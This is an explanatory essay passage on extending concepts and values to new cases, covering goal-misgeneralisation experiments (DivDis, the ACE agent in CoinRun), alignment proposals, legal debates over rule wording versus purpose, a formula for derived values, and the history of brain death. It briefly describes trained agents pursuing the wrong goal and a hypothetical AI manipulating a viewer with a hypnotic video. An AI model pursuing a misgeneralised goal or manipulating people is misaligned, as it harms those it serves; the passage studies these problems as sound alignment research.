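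Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the difference between what the best policy would earn in a level and what the agent earns. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so a program that searches for high regret will keep presenting those levels, even if nobody has noticed the problem. The guarantee is easy to prove when the agent can see which level it is in, because some policy then has zero regret in every level. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε in every level, including those it meets after training.

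Real training only approximates this. Of the versions Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, the most flexible learned the right goal even when only one training level in 100,000 separated the two goals. But it needed an exact calculation of the best score in each level. When it had to estimate that score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in the hardest game.

The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. That is reasonable for cheese, since anyone can tell whether the mouse has reached it. With a value concept, often nobody has decided what the reward should be in the unusual cases. Someone has to make that decision before more training data can help with them.

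### Making hypotheses disagree

Concept extrapolation aims to work with less, using examples of the new setting that nobody has labelled. One way to do this is called diversification. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, explain their version, DivDis, with a program that learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could be sorting by animal or by background. DivDis keeps both possibilities open and proceeds as follows:

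1. Train one neural network with several "heads", each of which gives its own answer. Every head must fit the labelled pictures.
2. Show the heads unlabelled pictures from the new setting, which include cows on sand, and train them to answer as independently of each other as possible.
3. Choose one head, for instance by asking a person to label the pictures on which the heads disagree most.

The second step penalises a quantity called mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's:

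Σ p(a, b) · log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))], added up over every pair of answers a and b

Here p(a, b) is the share of new pictures for which the first head answers a and the second answers b. If disagreement were rewarded directly, a head could reverse another head's answers while relying on the same feature. Suppose the new pictures show cows and camels on grass and sand in equal numbers.

| Pair of heads | Share of pictures on which they disagree | Mutual information |
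|---|---|---|
| Both sort by animal | 0 | 1 bit |
| One by animal, one by background | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| One by animal, one the reverse of it | 1 | 1 bit |

The penalty favours the middle pair, the only one that relies on different features. A further, optional penalty stops a head from giving the same answer for every new picture.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of birds, with training data in which every waterbird appeared against water and every landbird against land. On the group of pictures it handled worst, DivDis was 82.4% accurate. When the researchers instead trained two networks separately and chose between them in the same way, worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, probably because both networks had learned to rely on the background. On photographs of celebrities, DivDis scored 55.0% on its worst group. A rival method scored 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with labels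 that marked the groups, but only 40.6% without them.

The third step needs information that the first two don't supply. Both heads fit every labelled picture, so the old labels don't show which one is right. A person can show this by labelling one picture of a cow on sand, because they already know that the labels were about animals. Lee and colleagues also suggest displaying the part of a picture that each head relies on. This needs no new label, but someone still has to recognise which part matters.

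### What the ACE agent did

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same idea to CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They first trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, saving images but receiving no reward. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

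The researchers then built two agents. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidate rewards. For the other, a person looked at two pictures, each showing what success would look like under one candidate, and picked the one with the coin. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

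| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always goes right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, averaging both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after a person chose | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The baseline does so well because an agent that runs and jumps to the right often hits the coin by accident. The paper describes the last result as a "16.20% improvement", but this is a difference in percentage points, and the ACE agent got the coin about 29% more often than the baseline. The paper also reports a "more than four-fold improvement" over the standard agent, which compares how far each agent beat the baseline. The ACE agent got the coin in only about a fifth more levels than the standard agent.

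The change in goal still seems real. In one level that the paper illustrates, the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turns back to get the coin. Some of the gain might come from the ACE agent's extra 100,000 steps of practice, but that is very little next to the 200 million steps of the original training. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.30% of levels. Without a comparison agent trained on randomly placed coins from the start, we can't tell how many of those misses come from a faulty goal rather than a lack of skill.

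ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how it generates its candidates, so other researchers cannot check whether it would find equally good ones in other settings. The machine produced a short list that included the intended goal, and a person chose from it. Armstrong and colleagues leave it to later papers to have the agent choose for itself. The prudent agent did not need a person, but it never determined which goal was intended. It could pursue both candidates because an agent can pick up the coin and still run to the end. If one candidate had rewarded what the other punished, averaging them would have been of little use.

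### Will the right meaning be on the list?

Armstrong said on the podcast AXRP that one of the bigger challenges is having the right extrapolation among the candidates at all, and that too many people focus on how to choose between candidates. His example is an AI that learns from videos of happy people. "Produce videos of happy people" fits its training perfectly, so "make people happy" can never fit better. If the AI is undecided between the two, he thinks most of the problem is solved. He believes a system with a good model of the world would find "make people happy" fairly easily, since the videos have far more to do with happy people than with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He adds that he has not proved this.

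The number of candidate rules grows very quickly with the number of features. With two yes-or-no features that always agree in training, four rules fit the training data, because a rule can give either answer in each of the two cases where the features differ. With three such features, 64 rules fit, and with four, 16,384 do. A method can't present them all to a person, so it has to favour some kinds of rule over others.

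Lying shows how this could go wrong. The usual examples fit the three rules from the first section, which define a lie as a false statement (A), a dishonest one (B) or one that is both (C). They also fit a fourth rule, under which either is enough. If all four combinations of true or false and honest or dishonest are equally common in the new data, A and B are the only two of these rules whose answers are independent of each other. A two-headed network that minimises mutual information would therefore find A and B and miss C, which many of the adults in Turri and Turri's experiment seemed to follow. More heads might find C, but a person would then have more candidate rules to judge.

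The candidates also depend on what the new data contain. Armstrong describes a program that learns from images of two handwritten zeros, one above the other, and of two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of any digit would distinguish the two kinds of image equally well. If the unlabelled images mix zeros with ones, the useful split is between top and bottom digits. If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful split is between left and right halves. The new data are a useful guide when they vary in the way that matters, but they would not help the anaesthetic robot of the previous section. Its sensors can't tell the two kinds of still patient apart, so no hypothesis about the sensor data could treat them differently.

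### One heir or several?

Even a complete list of candidates may contain more than one good answer. Armstrong's example is temperature, which originally meant how hot or cold something feels. Physicists now define it through energy and entropy, while neuroscientists study the sensation, and he regards both as direct descendants of the old idea. Other old ideas, such as the ancient Greek elements of air and fire, have no real counterpart in modern physics, although the prediction that a stone will sink in a pond still holds.

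Among moral concepts, he admires how "all men are created equal" was extended to votes for women. The extension contradicted what the writers of that sentence intended, but he thinks one led fairly directly to the other. He also thinks that people who started again from their raw feelings about fairness might arrive at something quite unlike legal equality. He accepts that judging whether a concept has extended well depends on our values. This example may therefore seem successful partly because the people assessing it grew up with the result.

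The definition of concept extrapolation, on which an extended concept should keep "as much of its meaning as possible", picks out one extension only if there is a way to compare amounts of meaning. If one extension of "temperature" keeps the link to how hot things feel and another keeps the role in physics, we can't tell from the definition which has kept more.

Armstrong has tried to describe such changes mathematically. Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, represents a picture of the world by a set of features, a set of possible situations and a probability distribution Q over those situations. A relation r links the situations in an old model to those in a new one, and for any set of old situations E₀ and new situations E₁ it must satisfy

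Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)) and Q₁(E₁) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(E₁))

Neither model may therefore give a set of situations more probability than the other gives to its counterparts. This condition covers changes that only add detail, such as describing a gas by its moving atoms instead of its pressure and temperature. But Armstrong says that most changes of model also correct the old probabilities, and that his formalism does not yet integrate such corrections. He told the AXRP podcast that the formalism is general enough to allow toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. Researchers can use it to describe the problem, but it does not include a rule for choosing which concept in the new model should replace the old one.

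His interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a more basic worry. Filan wants a high bank balance. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, is longer each day than ever before. Filan's past behaviour therefore fits two goals equally well. One is to always have a high balance. The other is to have a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one from then on. This is the same problem as Goodman's "grue" emeralds.

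Armstrong replied that nothing else people value reverses for no reason, and that people would reject such a reversal if asked. He also suggested that strange extensions would cancel out in an average, since for every goal that flips there is another that doubles in strength. Filan pointed out that the ordinary goal and its reverse would cancel out too, leaving an agent that wants nothing. Armstrong then compared the problem to induction about facts, where a reasoner must also start by treating some patterns as more likely than others. The comparison seems right, and it means a machine has to start with some idea of which differences matter to people. The unlabelled data can't supply that idea, because the length of the blockchain varies there too.

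### Is this most of the alignment problem?

Franklin and colleagues call concept extrapolation necessary for AI alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. An online post, *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, repeats the stronger claim that fully understanding how to extrapolate values is "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment. It then considers two proposals for doing without that understanding.

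Steven Byrnes proposes that an AI should act only in ways that ordinary people would find acceptable, and do nothing when a plan looks too strange. The post objects that a plan can look normal and still be dangerous. For example, an AI might make an ordinary-looking video whose colours happen to hypnotise its only viewer. Byrnes replies that the AI itself, rather than people outside it, would check the whole plan, as it understands it, against its own concept of acceptable behaviour. This answers the objection as long as the AI's concept of "acceptable" excludes a form of manipulation nobody has seen before, so the proposal still relies on some concept extrapolation.

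Rohin Shah proposes that a well-motivated AI should ask people what they want. The post replies that knowing when to ask already requires an understanding of human values. Asking "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is normally pointless, but not if a cat is trapped between the machine and the wall. Shah's position is persuasive, because a person who wanted to help an alien could begin by learning how it thinks and be very careful in the meantime. She would make mistakes, but probably not catastrophic ones, and she would not need to know in advance how the alien's values extend to every case.

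The claim of necessity is therefore convincing only in a modest form. Any system that faces new situations has to extend some concepts, including "important" and "harmless", if only to know when to stop and ask. That doesn't mean the system must be able to extend every human value to every strange case by itself, and according to the post, an aligned AI need not know all of human values.

The claim that extrapolation is "almost sufficient" is harder to defend. A system might work out exactly what people mean by harm and still pursue something else. In the ACE experiment, producing the right candidate did not by itself redirect the agent, and the researchers had to retrain it with that candidate as its reward. Extrapolation also requires some agreement about whose concept the machine should extend. That question doesn't arise when a single person chooses between two pictures of a video game.

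Experimental support has grown slowly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made real progress in 2025, but on the easier version of the problem, in which the correct reward is available in the new cases. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) sets out a plan for a small research team to work on the harder version. The team would aim to produce public benchmarks and demonstrations on toy problems, among other results.

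## Should the reason behind a value decide new cases?

A parent who forbids a child to touch the stove wants to prevent burns. That reason also applies to a hot clothes iron, which looks nothing like a stove, but not to a toy stove that looks just like the real one. People can therefore judge a new case by asking what a value is for and whether that reason holds in the new case, rather than by how closely it resembles old ones. Lawyers have argued about this approach for decades, because following a rule's wording and following its purpose can lead to different results.

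### A truck in the park

The best-known version of the argument begins with *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), in which the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are doubtful. Hart calls the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He argues that general words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use them to tell each other what to do. In the penumbra, logic alone can't settle whether something like a toy car counts as a vehicle under the rule, so a judge has to decide, and a sound decision depends on some view of what the law ought to be. Hart was a legal positivist, meaning that he treated what the law is and what it ought to be as separate questions. He thought they stay separate in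 the core, where a judge can exclude a car without asking whether excluding it is a good idea.

Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that purpose matters in the core too. He asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to put a Second World War truck in perfect working order on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. In Fuller's view, an ordinary car is an easy case only because it would defeat any purpose the rule is likely to have. A noisy car must stay out whether the rule exists to keep the park quiet or to protect people on foot, so nobody has to ask which purpose it serves.

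Fuller's second example is a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who has fallen asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the second man, let the passenger go, and still be faithful to the law.

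Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers the sleeping passenger the better example, because the passenger is undoubtedly asleep, while someone might say that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. Schauer also thinks that both examples count against Fuller's own view that a word's meaning depends on the particular setting. If veterans wanted to plant a bed of poppies as a memorial, nobody would think of the rule about vehicles. The truck is a puzzle only because the word "vehicle" applies to it regardless of the rule's purpose.

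New cases can therefore cause two kinds of trouble. Sometimes it is unclear whether the word applies, as with "cat" in Waismann's example of a cat that grows to a gigantic size. In other cases, such as the sleeping passenger, the word clearly applies but the result looks wrong. Both problems also arise with values, since people may be unsure whether something new is a harm, or may be sure that it is but doubt that it calls for the usual response.

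Following a law's purpose can prevent terrible results. In 1889 a New York court considered the case of Elmer Palmer, who had killed his grandfather and stood to inherit under the grandfather's will. The majority and the dissenting judge agreed that the statute, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

The argument for keeping to a rule's wording is that judges and police officers who may depart from it whenever its purpose seems to require it will sometimes get the purpose wrong. Suppose one vehicle in twenty would do no harm in the park. A warden who excludes every vehicle is wrong 5% of the time, while a warden who judges each one by its likely effects, and misjudges one in ten, is wrong 10% of the time. Clear wording also lets people who disagree about what is good know what to expect. Schauer mentions a driver with a family and a picnic who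 sees the sign and turns round. On this view, it is better to accept an occasional bad result than to give officials the power to rewrite rules. In 1978 the United States Supreme Court enforced the plain words of the Endangered Species Act to protect a three-inch fish, at a cost of millions of dollars, and Congress then amended the act.

These arguments for following the wording are strongest where someone has enacted a text and others have planned around it. Most values have no official text. A person who learned "do not harm" from examples and a few short sentences has little reason to treat the exact words as binding, so Fuller's approach suits values better than statutes. But people also rely on each other's values. If a doctor promises never to lie to patients, a patient may want the doctor to keep that promise even when a lie would serve its purpose.

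### What people do with a rule

Hart and Fuller disagreed partly about how people actually think, which experiments can test. In 2020 Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida reported four studies, run in Portuguese with mostly Brazilian volunteers. In the first, 272 people read that a restaurant owner, after a dog ran around and barked, had banned dogs to spare customers the nuisance. Each person then judged four of eight possible violations. Almost everyone (97%) said that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, and 96% said the same of one in a realistic pig costume, but only 7% said that a goldfish did. A guide dog is a dog but serves a purpose of its own and need not bother anyone, and 48% said that it broke the rule.

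The second study varied wording and purpose separately. Suppose a man bans shoes in his flat to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the wording of the rule but leaves the floor clean, while a guest with muddy bare feet dirties the floor without breaking the wording. The 200 participants judged cases like these under four rules, including Hart's. They had an estimated 62% chance of seeing a violation when someone broke only the wording, and a 22% chance when someone defeated only the purpose. People with legal training showed the same pattern.

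So far the results favour Hart, but these participants rated the wording and the purpose while also judging the violation, which may have encouraged them to separate wording from purpose. In the third study, each of 175 participants judged four cases from a set of 24 borderline ones and answered only one kind of question about them. In one case, a driver dictates a message to his phone and crashes, although the law forbids sending text messages while driving. Across the cases, judgments that someone broke the rule correlated with other participants' judgments that he broke its wording (0.55) and that he deserved blame (0.61).

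The fourth study used clear cases again to test whether the extra questions caused the difference. Its 364 participants rated their agreement that someone broke the rule, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Some also rated whether the person was morally to blame.

| | Harmless act that breaks the wording | Harmful act that the wording does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| No question about blame | 3.46 | 3.54 |
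| Question about blame | 4.58 | 3.45 |

When people judged spontaneously, they treated the two kinds of act alike. When they could also record their moral view, they gave more weight to the wording. Nearly all of the change came from people becoming more willing to call the harmless acts violations.

The researchers offer two explanations that both fit the data. Perhaps the ordinary concept of a rule includes both wording and purpose, and a separate question about blame leads people to set purpose aside. Or perhaps the concept concerns only wording, but people don't like to say that a blameless person broke a rule unless they can also say that the person did nothing wrong. If the second explanation is right, many spontaneous judgments are really excuses, and anyone training a machine on human verdicts would need to know whether "she didn't break the rule" means just that or "she shouldn't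 be punished." Neither explanation settles which reading a judge should adopt.

### Inferring one value from another

Reasons may also help with the value generalization problem from the first section, in which a machine must predict values a person has never expressed. Statistics can predict some of these values. For example, a music service can use the tastes of similar listeners to predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. But de Font-Reaulx argues that this approach fails for highly personal situations and unprecedented events, because few or no other people have faced anything similar.

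His answer is that most values depend on other values. People want many things only because they expect them to lead to something else, so a machine that knows the more basic values and the person's beliefs can work out the others. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ), added up over the outcomes xᵢ that o affects

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of *o*, which is what it is worth to the person apart from its effects. Impact measures how much difference *o* makes to the chance of another outcome *x*, weighted by how much the person cares about *x*:

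Impact(o, x) = [V(x) · P(x | o) + V(not x) · P(not x | o)] − [V(x) · P(x | not o) + V(not x) · P(not x | not o)]

P(x | o) is the probability, according to the person, that *x* happens if *o* does. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 0.3 to 0.1. (The numbers are invented.) The impact of vaccination on flu is then

[−100 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9] − [−100 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7] = −10 + 30 = +20

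If vaccination has no intrinsic value for her, it is worth +20. If she dislikes needles enough that r(o) is −5, it is worth +15. If she is already immune, the two risks are equal and the impact is zero.

The probabilities have to reflect what *o* would cause, not what tends to accompany it, so de Font-Reaulx defines them by what would happen if someone brought *o* about. For example, if nurses get vaccinated more often than other people and also catch flu more often, vaccinated people might have more flu on average even though the vaccine protects each of them. The list of effects also has to avoid double counting. If Miriam's −100 for flu already includes the wages she would lose, lost wages shouldn't be listed as a separate effect of vaccination.

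De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have neglected these links because they usually represent values by a utility function, which leaves out the reasons behind those values. Such a function can record that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values vaccination because it prevents flu. A machine trained on her behavior might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then keep arranging vaccinations for her even if flu died out, while a machine that represented her reason would stop.

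The same reasoning applies to the memorial truck. If keeping vehicles out of the park is valuable only because it prevents accidents, and a truck on a pedestal causes none, then keeping that truck out has no value. This is Fuller's argument in numerical form, and it doesn't require judging how closely the truck resembles other vehicles.

De Font-Reaulx gives an argument and a formula but no working system, and his examples favour the formula. Nearly everyone wants to avoid pain and illness, so it is easy to predict that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. His list of things people value also includes freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool. The formula helps with these only to the extent that people value them for the sake of something else.

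The formula's predictions also depend on the person's beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. Someone might want to smoke only because he believes that smoking is harmless. The formula correctly predicts that he values smoking, but this does not establish whether a machine should help him smoke. De Font-Reaulx leaves that question open.

### Where reasons stop

Every chain of reasons ends at a value with no further reason behind it. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. At that point the sum of impacts no longer helps, and the answer depends only on r(o), which the formula takes as given. For example, engineers might build a machine that behaves as if it were in pain. Miriam may object to pain for its own sake, wherever it occurs,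 but she has no more basic value that determines whether she would, or should, object to whatever is happening in the machine.

This example is difficult partly because nobody knows whether "pain" applies to the machine. Reasons are also made up of concepts, each with its own core and penumbra. If the rule about vehicles exists to keep visitors safe, a warden must decide whether a small drone that films people makes them less safe. Asking for the reason replaces a question about "vehicle" with a question about "safe". This is often progress, because the second question may be easier or closer to what matters, but it is still about how far a concept extends.

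Reasons can also conflict, just as surface features can. Fuller's car was an easy case because quiet and safety were both reasons to exclude it. An electric car makes little noise but can still knock someone down, so a rule meant only to preserve quiet would allow it, while a rule meant for safety would exclude it. A learner who has seen only noisy cars has no evidence about which purpose the rule serves.

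An ambulance raises a different conflict, because it endangers people on foot, which the rule is meant to prevent, but someone in the park may die without it. Schauer reports that Hart later accepted that a legal system could use a rule's purpose to mark out its core. Hart did not accept that judges may set aside both the wording and the purpose for the sake of justice in general, an idea Schauer suspects Fuller would have had more sympathy with. When extending a value, it is hard to avoid asking whether such broader considerations should override its purpose. De Font-Reaulx's formula handles the ambulance by adding up its effects, which works if the person has already weighed a life against a small risk of injury, but the formula does not specify what the weights should be.

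The hardest choice may be how generally to state the reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a case in which someone fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable although it had no contract with the drinker. The ginger beer could accurately be described as a drink, something to consume, an article for human use, or a thing that could injure people if its maker was careless. If the ruling concerns drinks, it does not cover a tin of bad meat. If it concerns things people consume, it covers the meat but not a shirt containing a chemical that burns the skin. If it concerns articles for human use, it covers the shirt as well.

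The court's reasoning usually supports one level over the others, but different reasons for the same ruling can lead to opposite results. Suppose the law holds that a woman has not consented to sex if the man was impersonating her husband. The rule also covers a man impersonating her boyfriend if the reason for it is that people agree to intimacy with a particular person, but not if the reason is that the deception led her into adultery, a different act from the one she agreed to. The two cases are equally similar under either reason. As in structure mapping, the similarity suggests an inference, but someone has to judge which relation justified the original verdict.

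A value's purpose should usually take priority over its wording when the purpose is clear and no weightier consideration opposes it. But someone who cites "the reason" for a value in a disputed case may have let the verdict they wanted determine which reason they chose, how much weight they gave it or how broadly they applied it. One safeguard is to commit to a reason in one case and accept what it implies in the next, roughly as courts do when they follow precedent.

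### Following a case or distinguishing it

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, past decisions bind later courts. A court facing a case within the scope of an earlier ruling must either follow the ruling or distinguish it, which means pointing to a difference that justifies another result. For example, a trustee, who manages property for someone else, may wrongly give some of it to a person who knows nothing of the wrong and has paid nothing. A court orders the property returned. In a later case, an equally innocent recipient has used the property as security for a loan. The second court may let the recipient keep it, because returning it would do more damage than in the first case.

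The second court cannot rely on the recipient's innocence alone, because the first recipient was innocent too. Doing so would imply that the first court weighed the reasons wrongly, and only some courts can overrule an earlier decision. The new ruling must be narrower than the old one and must leave the old result standing. The original reason for returning the property still applies in the second case, but a new fact outweighs it.

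People making personal decisions rarely accept this discipline. If a new case makes them doubt an old judgment, they can change it. Courts must sometimes follow even a mistaken decision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses why. Fairness alone doesn't justify this, because treating one person wrongly is no reason to treat the next person wrongly. Predictability is a better reason, since people can plan around decisions they can foresee. But the harm a mistaken decision does can outweigh this benefit, which is why some courts have the power to overrule.

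John Horty's "reason model" of precedent makes these constraints exact. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, sets it out in a few definitions. Each relevant fact favours one side or the other, and a reason is a set of facts that all favour the same side. A decided case consists of the facts X, the outcome, and the reason R that the court gave for it. The decision ranks reasons as follows:

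U < V if every fact in U was present in X and favoured the losing side, and V favours the winning side and includes every fact in R

A later court may make any decision that does not reverse a ranking already on record. Suppose a park warden admits a visitor on a mobility scooter because she cannot walk, although the scooter might hit someone. "Cannot walk" now outranks "dangerous". Next, a visitor who cannot walk arrives on a dangerous, loud quad bike. The warden cannot refuse him on the ground that the quad bike is dangerous, since that would reverse the ranking. But no earlier decision ranks "cannot walk" against "loud", so the warden may either refuse him because of the noise or admit him. That choice, and the reason for it, will affect a third visitor who cannot walk and uses a machine that is loud but harmless.

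| Decision about the quad bike | Reason given | What the warden may do about the third visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | It is loud | Must refuse |
| Refuse | It is loud and dangerous | May admit or refuse |
| Admit | The visitor cannot walk | Must admit |

The first two rows have the same outcome, but only the broader reason settles the next case. The wardens in the first and third rows have each been consistent, yet they must now treat the same visitor differently, and their consistency cannot show which of them is right. Deciding by reasons therefore does not remove the problem of the two schools that diverged over bullying.

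Real records also contain contradictions. If one warden had admitted the first scooter and another had refused an identical one because it was dangerous, no later decision could make the record consistent, and the original model would not apply. Canavotto studies a version, suggested by Horty, that forbids only *new* contradictions, and proves that at least one decision is always permissible under it. Checking is also practical, because although ten possible facts on each side produce more than a million pairs of opposing reasons, a shortcut needs at most 200 comparisons for a record of 100 cases.

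A computer could carry out these checks, but only after someone had listed the relevant facts and decided which side each one favours. If a visitor who cannot walk arrives with a drone that guides her and films everyone nearby, a warden must first decide whether filming counts against admission. If the warden decides that it does, he or she need not follow any earlier case, because none of them weighed filming. Precedent therefore constrains people least when a case has morally important features that no one has considered before.

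## What happened when medicine separated the signs of death?

Courts once found death an easy concept to apply. In 1957 a husband died at the scene of a car crash, and his wife died in hospital after 17 days in a coma. The order of two deaths can decide who inherits, and a petitioner asked the Arkansas courts to find that both had died in the crash, since neither ever woke up. The state's supreme court held that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead" and refused to consider the medical evidence.

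It used to be easy to tell whether someone was dead because the signs of death normally came together. If the heart stops, the brain dies within minutes. If the brain fails, breathing stops and then the heart does too. Mechanical ventilators changed this in the mid-twentieth century. A ventilator keeps oxygen in the blood of a patient whose brain has stopped working, and the heart can go on beating because it does not need the brain's signals. Doctors also learned to restart some stopped hearts before the brain died. Death is the first example of splintering that Franklin and colleagues give, and it is probably the best documented.

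### A new criterion in 1968

Ten years after the Arkansas ruling, the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School proposed irreversible coma as "a new criterion for death" in *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968). The patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no effort to breathe when doctors turned the ventilator off for three minutes, and no reflexes, such as pupils narrowing in bright light. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity was useful confirmation. Doctors also had to rule out low body temperature and sedative drugs, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

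The committee gave two reasons for the change. These patients were a burden on their families and occupied beds that others needed, and the old criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplant. Both are reasons to want permission to treat the patients as dead, but neither shows that they are dead. The committee also argued that an organ that has stopped working for good is dead for all practical purposes. That may be true of a brain, but it takes a further argument to show that the person is dead too. Robert Truog makes a similar point in The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018). The committee could tell which patients would never wake up, but he finds it "not entirely intuitive" that they are dead.

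The committee advised doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, since otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was still legally alive. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, explains that American doctors then had no generally accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator. Calling the patient dead solved that problem and also let surgeons take organs while blood was still flowing through them.

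A court soon had to decide whether such a patient was dead. In May 1968, surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain injury, about twenty hours after he arrived at the hospital. His family, who had not consented, sued for wrongful death. The surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead. The verdict did not settle whether the surgeons should have asked his family.

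### Two criteria in one law

In 1970, Kansas passed the first law to recognise brain death, at the request of a transplant programme. The law gave two definitions of death, one based on circulation and breathing and the other on the brain. Alexander Capron, a legal scholar, and Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, objected that it seemed to describe two kinds of death and that organ donors might face a different standard from everyone else. Other states wrote their own versions, so the same patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

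The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980 was a model law for states to adopt. Under it, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The brain stem controls breathing and many reflexes. Clinton counts 37 states that now have the act, and the others apply a similar standard.

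The act does not explain why two such different conditions should both count as death. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues proposed instead that all death is brain death, and that a heart that has stopped for long enough is only evidence of it. The presidential commission that supported the act thought this departed from tradition unnecessarily, and feared that philosophical arguments would reduce support for the act. Bernat and his colleagues replied that a standard of death must work in every case, not just most. The commission got the agreement it wanted but did not resolve the difficult cases.

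Other countries used different criteria for death. British doctors diagnose death when a patient has permanently lost the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe, so they do not need to establish that every part of the brain has stopped working. Japan's original transplant law, passed in 1997, applied brain criteria only to people who had agreed in writing to donate organs.

In New Jersey, doctors must use the heart-and-lung criterion instead if a patient has a religious objection to brain death, as *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains. In 2013, doctors in California declared a 13-year-old girl, Jahi McMath, brain dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she remained on a ventilator and legally alive for more than four years, until 2018, while still legally dead in California.

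### Does the body fall apart without the brain?

Bernat and his colleagues argued for treating brain death as death. They held that an organism is alive while its parts work together as a whole, and that the brain makes them do so. A defender quoted in *Death, unity, and the brain* describes a patient whose whole brain is destroyed as "simply a preparation of unintegrated individual subsystems". On this view, a ventilator only hides a death that has already happened, and the old and new criteria both detect the end of the organism.

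In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon published evidence against this. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* lists how long bodies in his cases lasted after the diagnosis: 161 for a week, 67 for two weeks, 32 for four weeks, 15 for two months and seven for more than six months. One boy became brain dead at four, after meningitis, and his heart kept beating until he was 24. He spent most of that time at home, with little more than a ventilator and a feeding tube. An autopsy found no identifiable nerve tissue inside his skull.

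Besides circulating blood, these bodies kept up their temperature, removed waste, healed wounds and fought infections, and some pregnant women's bodies sustained a fetus until it could survive birth. We can't tell from Shewmon's cases how often a brain-dead body could last this long, because he did not follow a representative group of patients. But if integration always ended when the brain stopped working, there should be no such cases.

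A ventilator moves air in and out of the lungs but does not heal wounds, so the reply that it does the integrating is hard to believe. People with high spinal injuries may also need a ventilator for life, and nobody doubts that they are alive. According to *How many ways can you die?*, Shewmon counts something as an organism if it has at least one property that belongs to the whole and arises from its parts working together. A defender of brain death could say that this requires too little integration, but would then have to say how much is enough and why the boy who lived to 24 had too little.

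In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, accepted that the brain is not the body's integrator. *Death pluralism* reports that the council kept brain death anyway, on the new grounds that a living organism must act on its surroundings to get what it needs. The council argued that a patient who can neither breathe unaided nor be conscious no longer does this. On this view, paralysed people on ventilators are alive because they are conscious. But fighting an infection also involves dealing with the outside world, so the council needed a good reason to leave it out.

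### Consciousness, or a line drawn by law

The philosopher Robert Veatch avoided the argument about integration by defining death as the irreversible loss of what matters most about being human, which he took to be consciousness. Shewmon's evidence does not count against this view, since a body can heal its wounds without consciousness. But the view implies that a permanently unconscious patient who breathes without a machine is dead.

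Clinton recounts several objections from the time. Richard Roelofs pointed out that a frog survives the loss of its brain tissue, and saw no reason to treat humans differently. Veatch could accept that the human organism survives too, because his claim was about the person. Elizabeth Linehan's objection is harder to answer. She argued that nobody can be sure a brain with some working parts has no consciousness, and that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than the reverse. That is a strong reason not to write Veatch's view into law, but it would lose its force if doctors could reliably detect consciousness.

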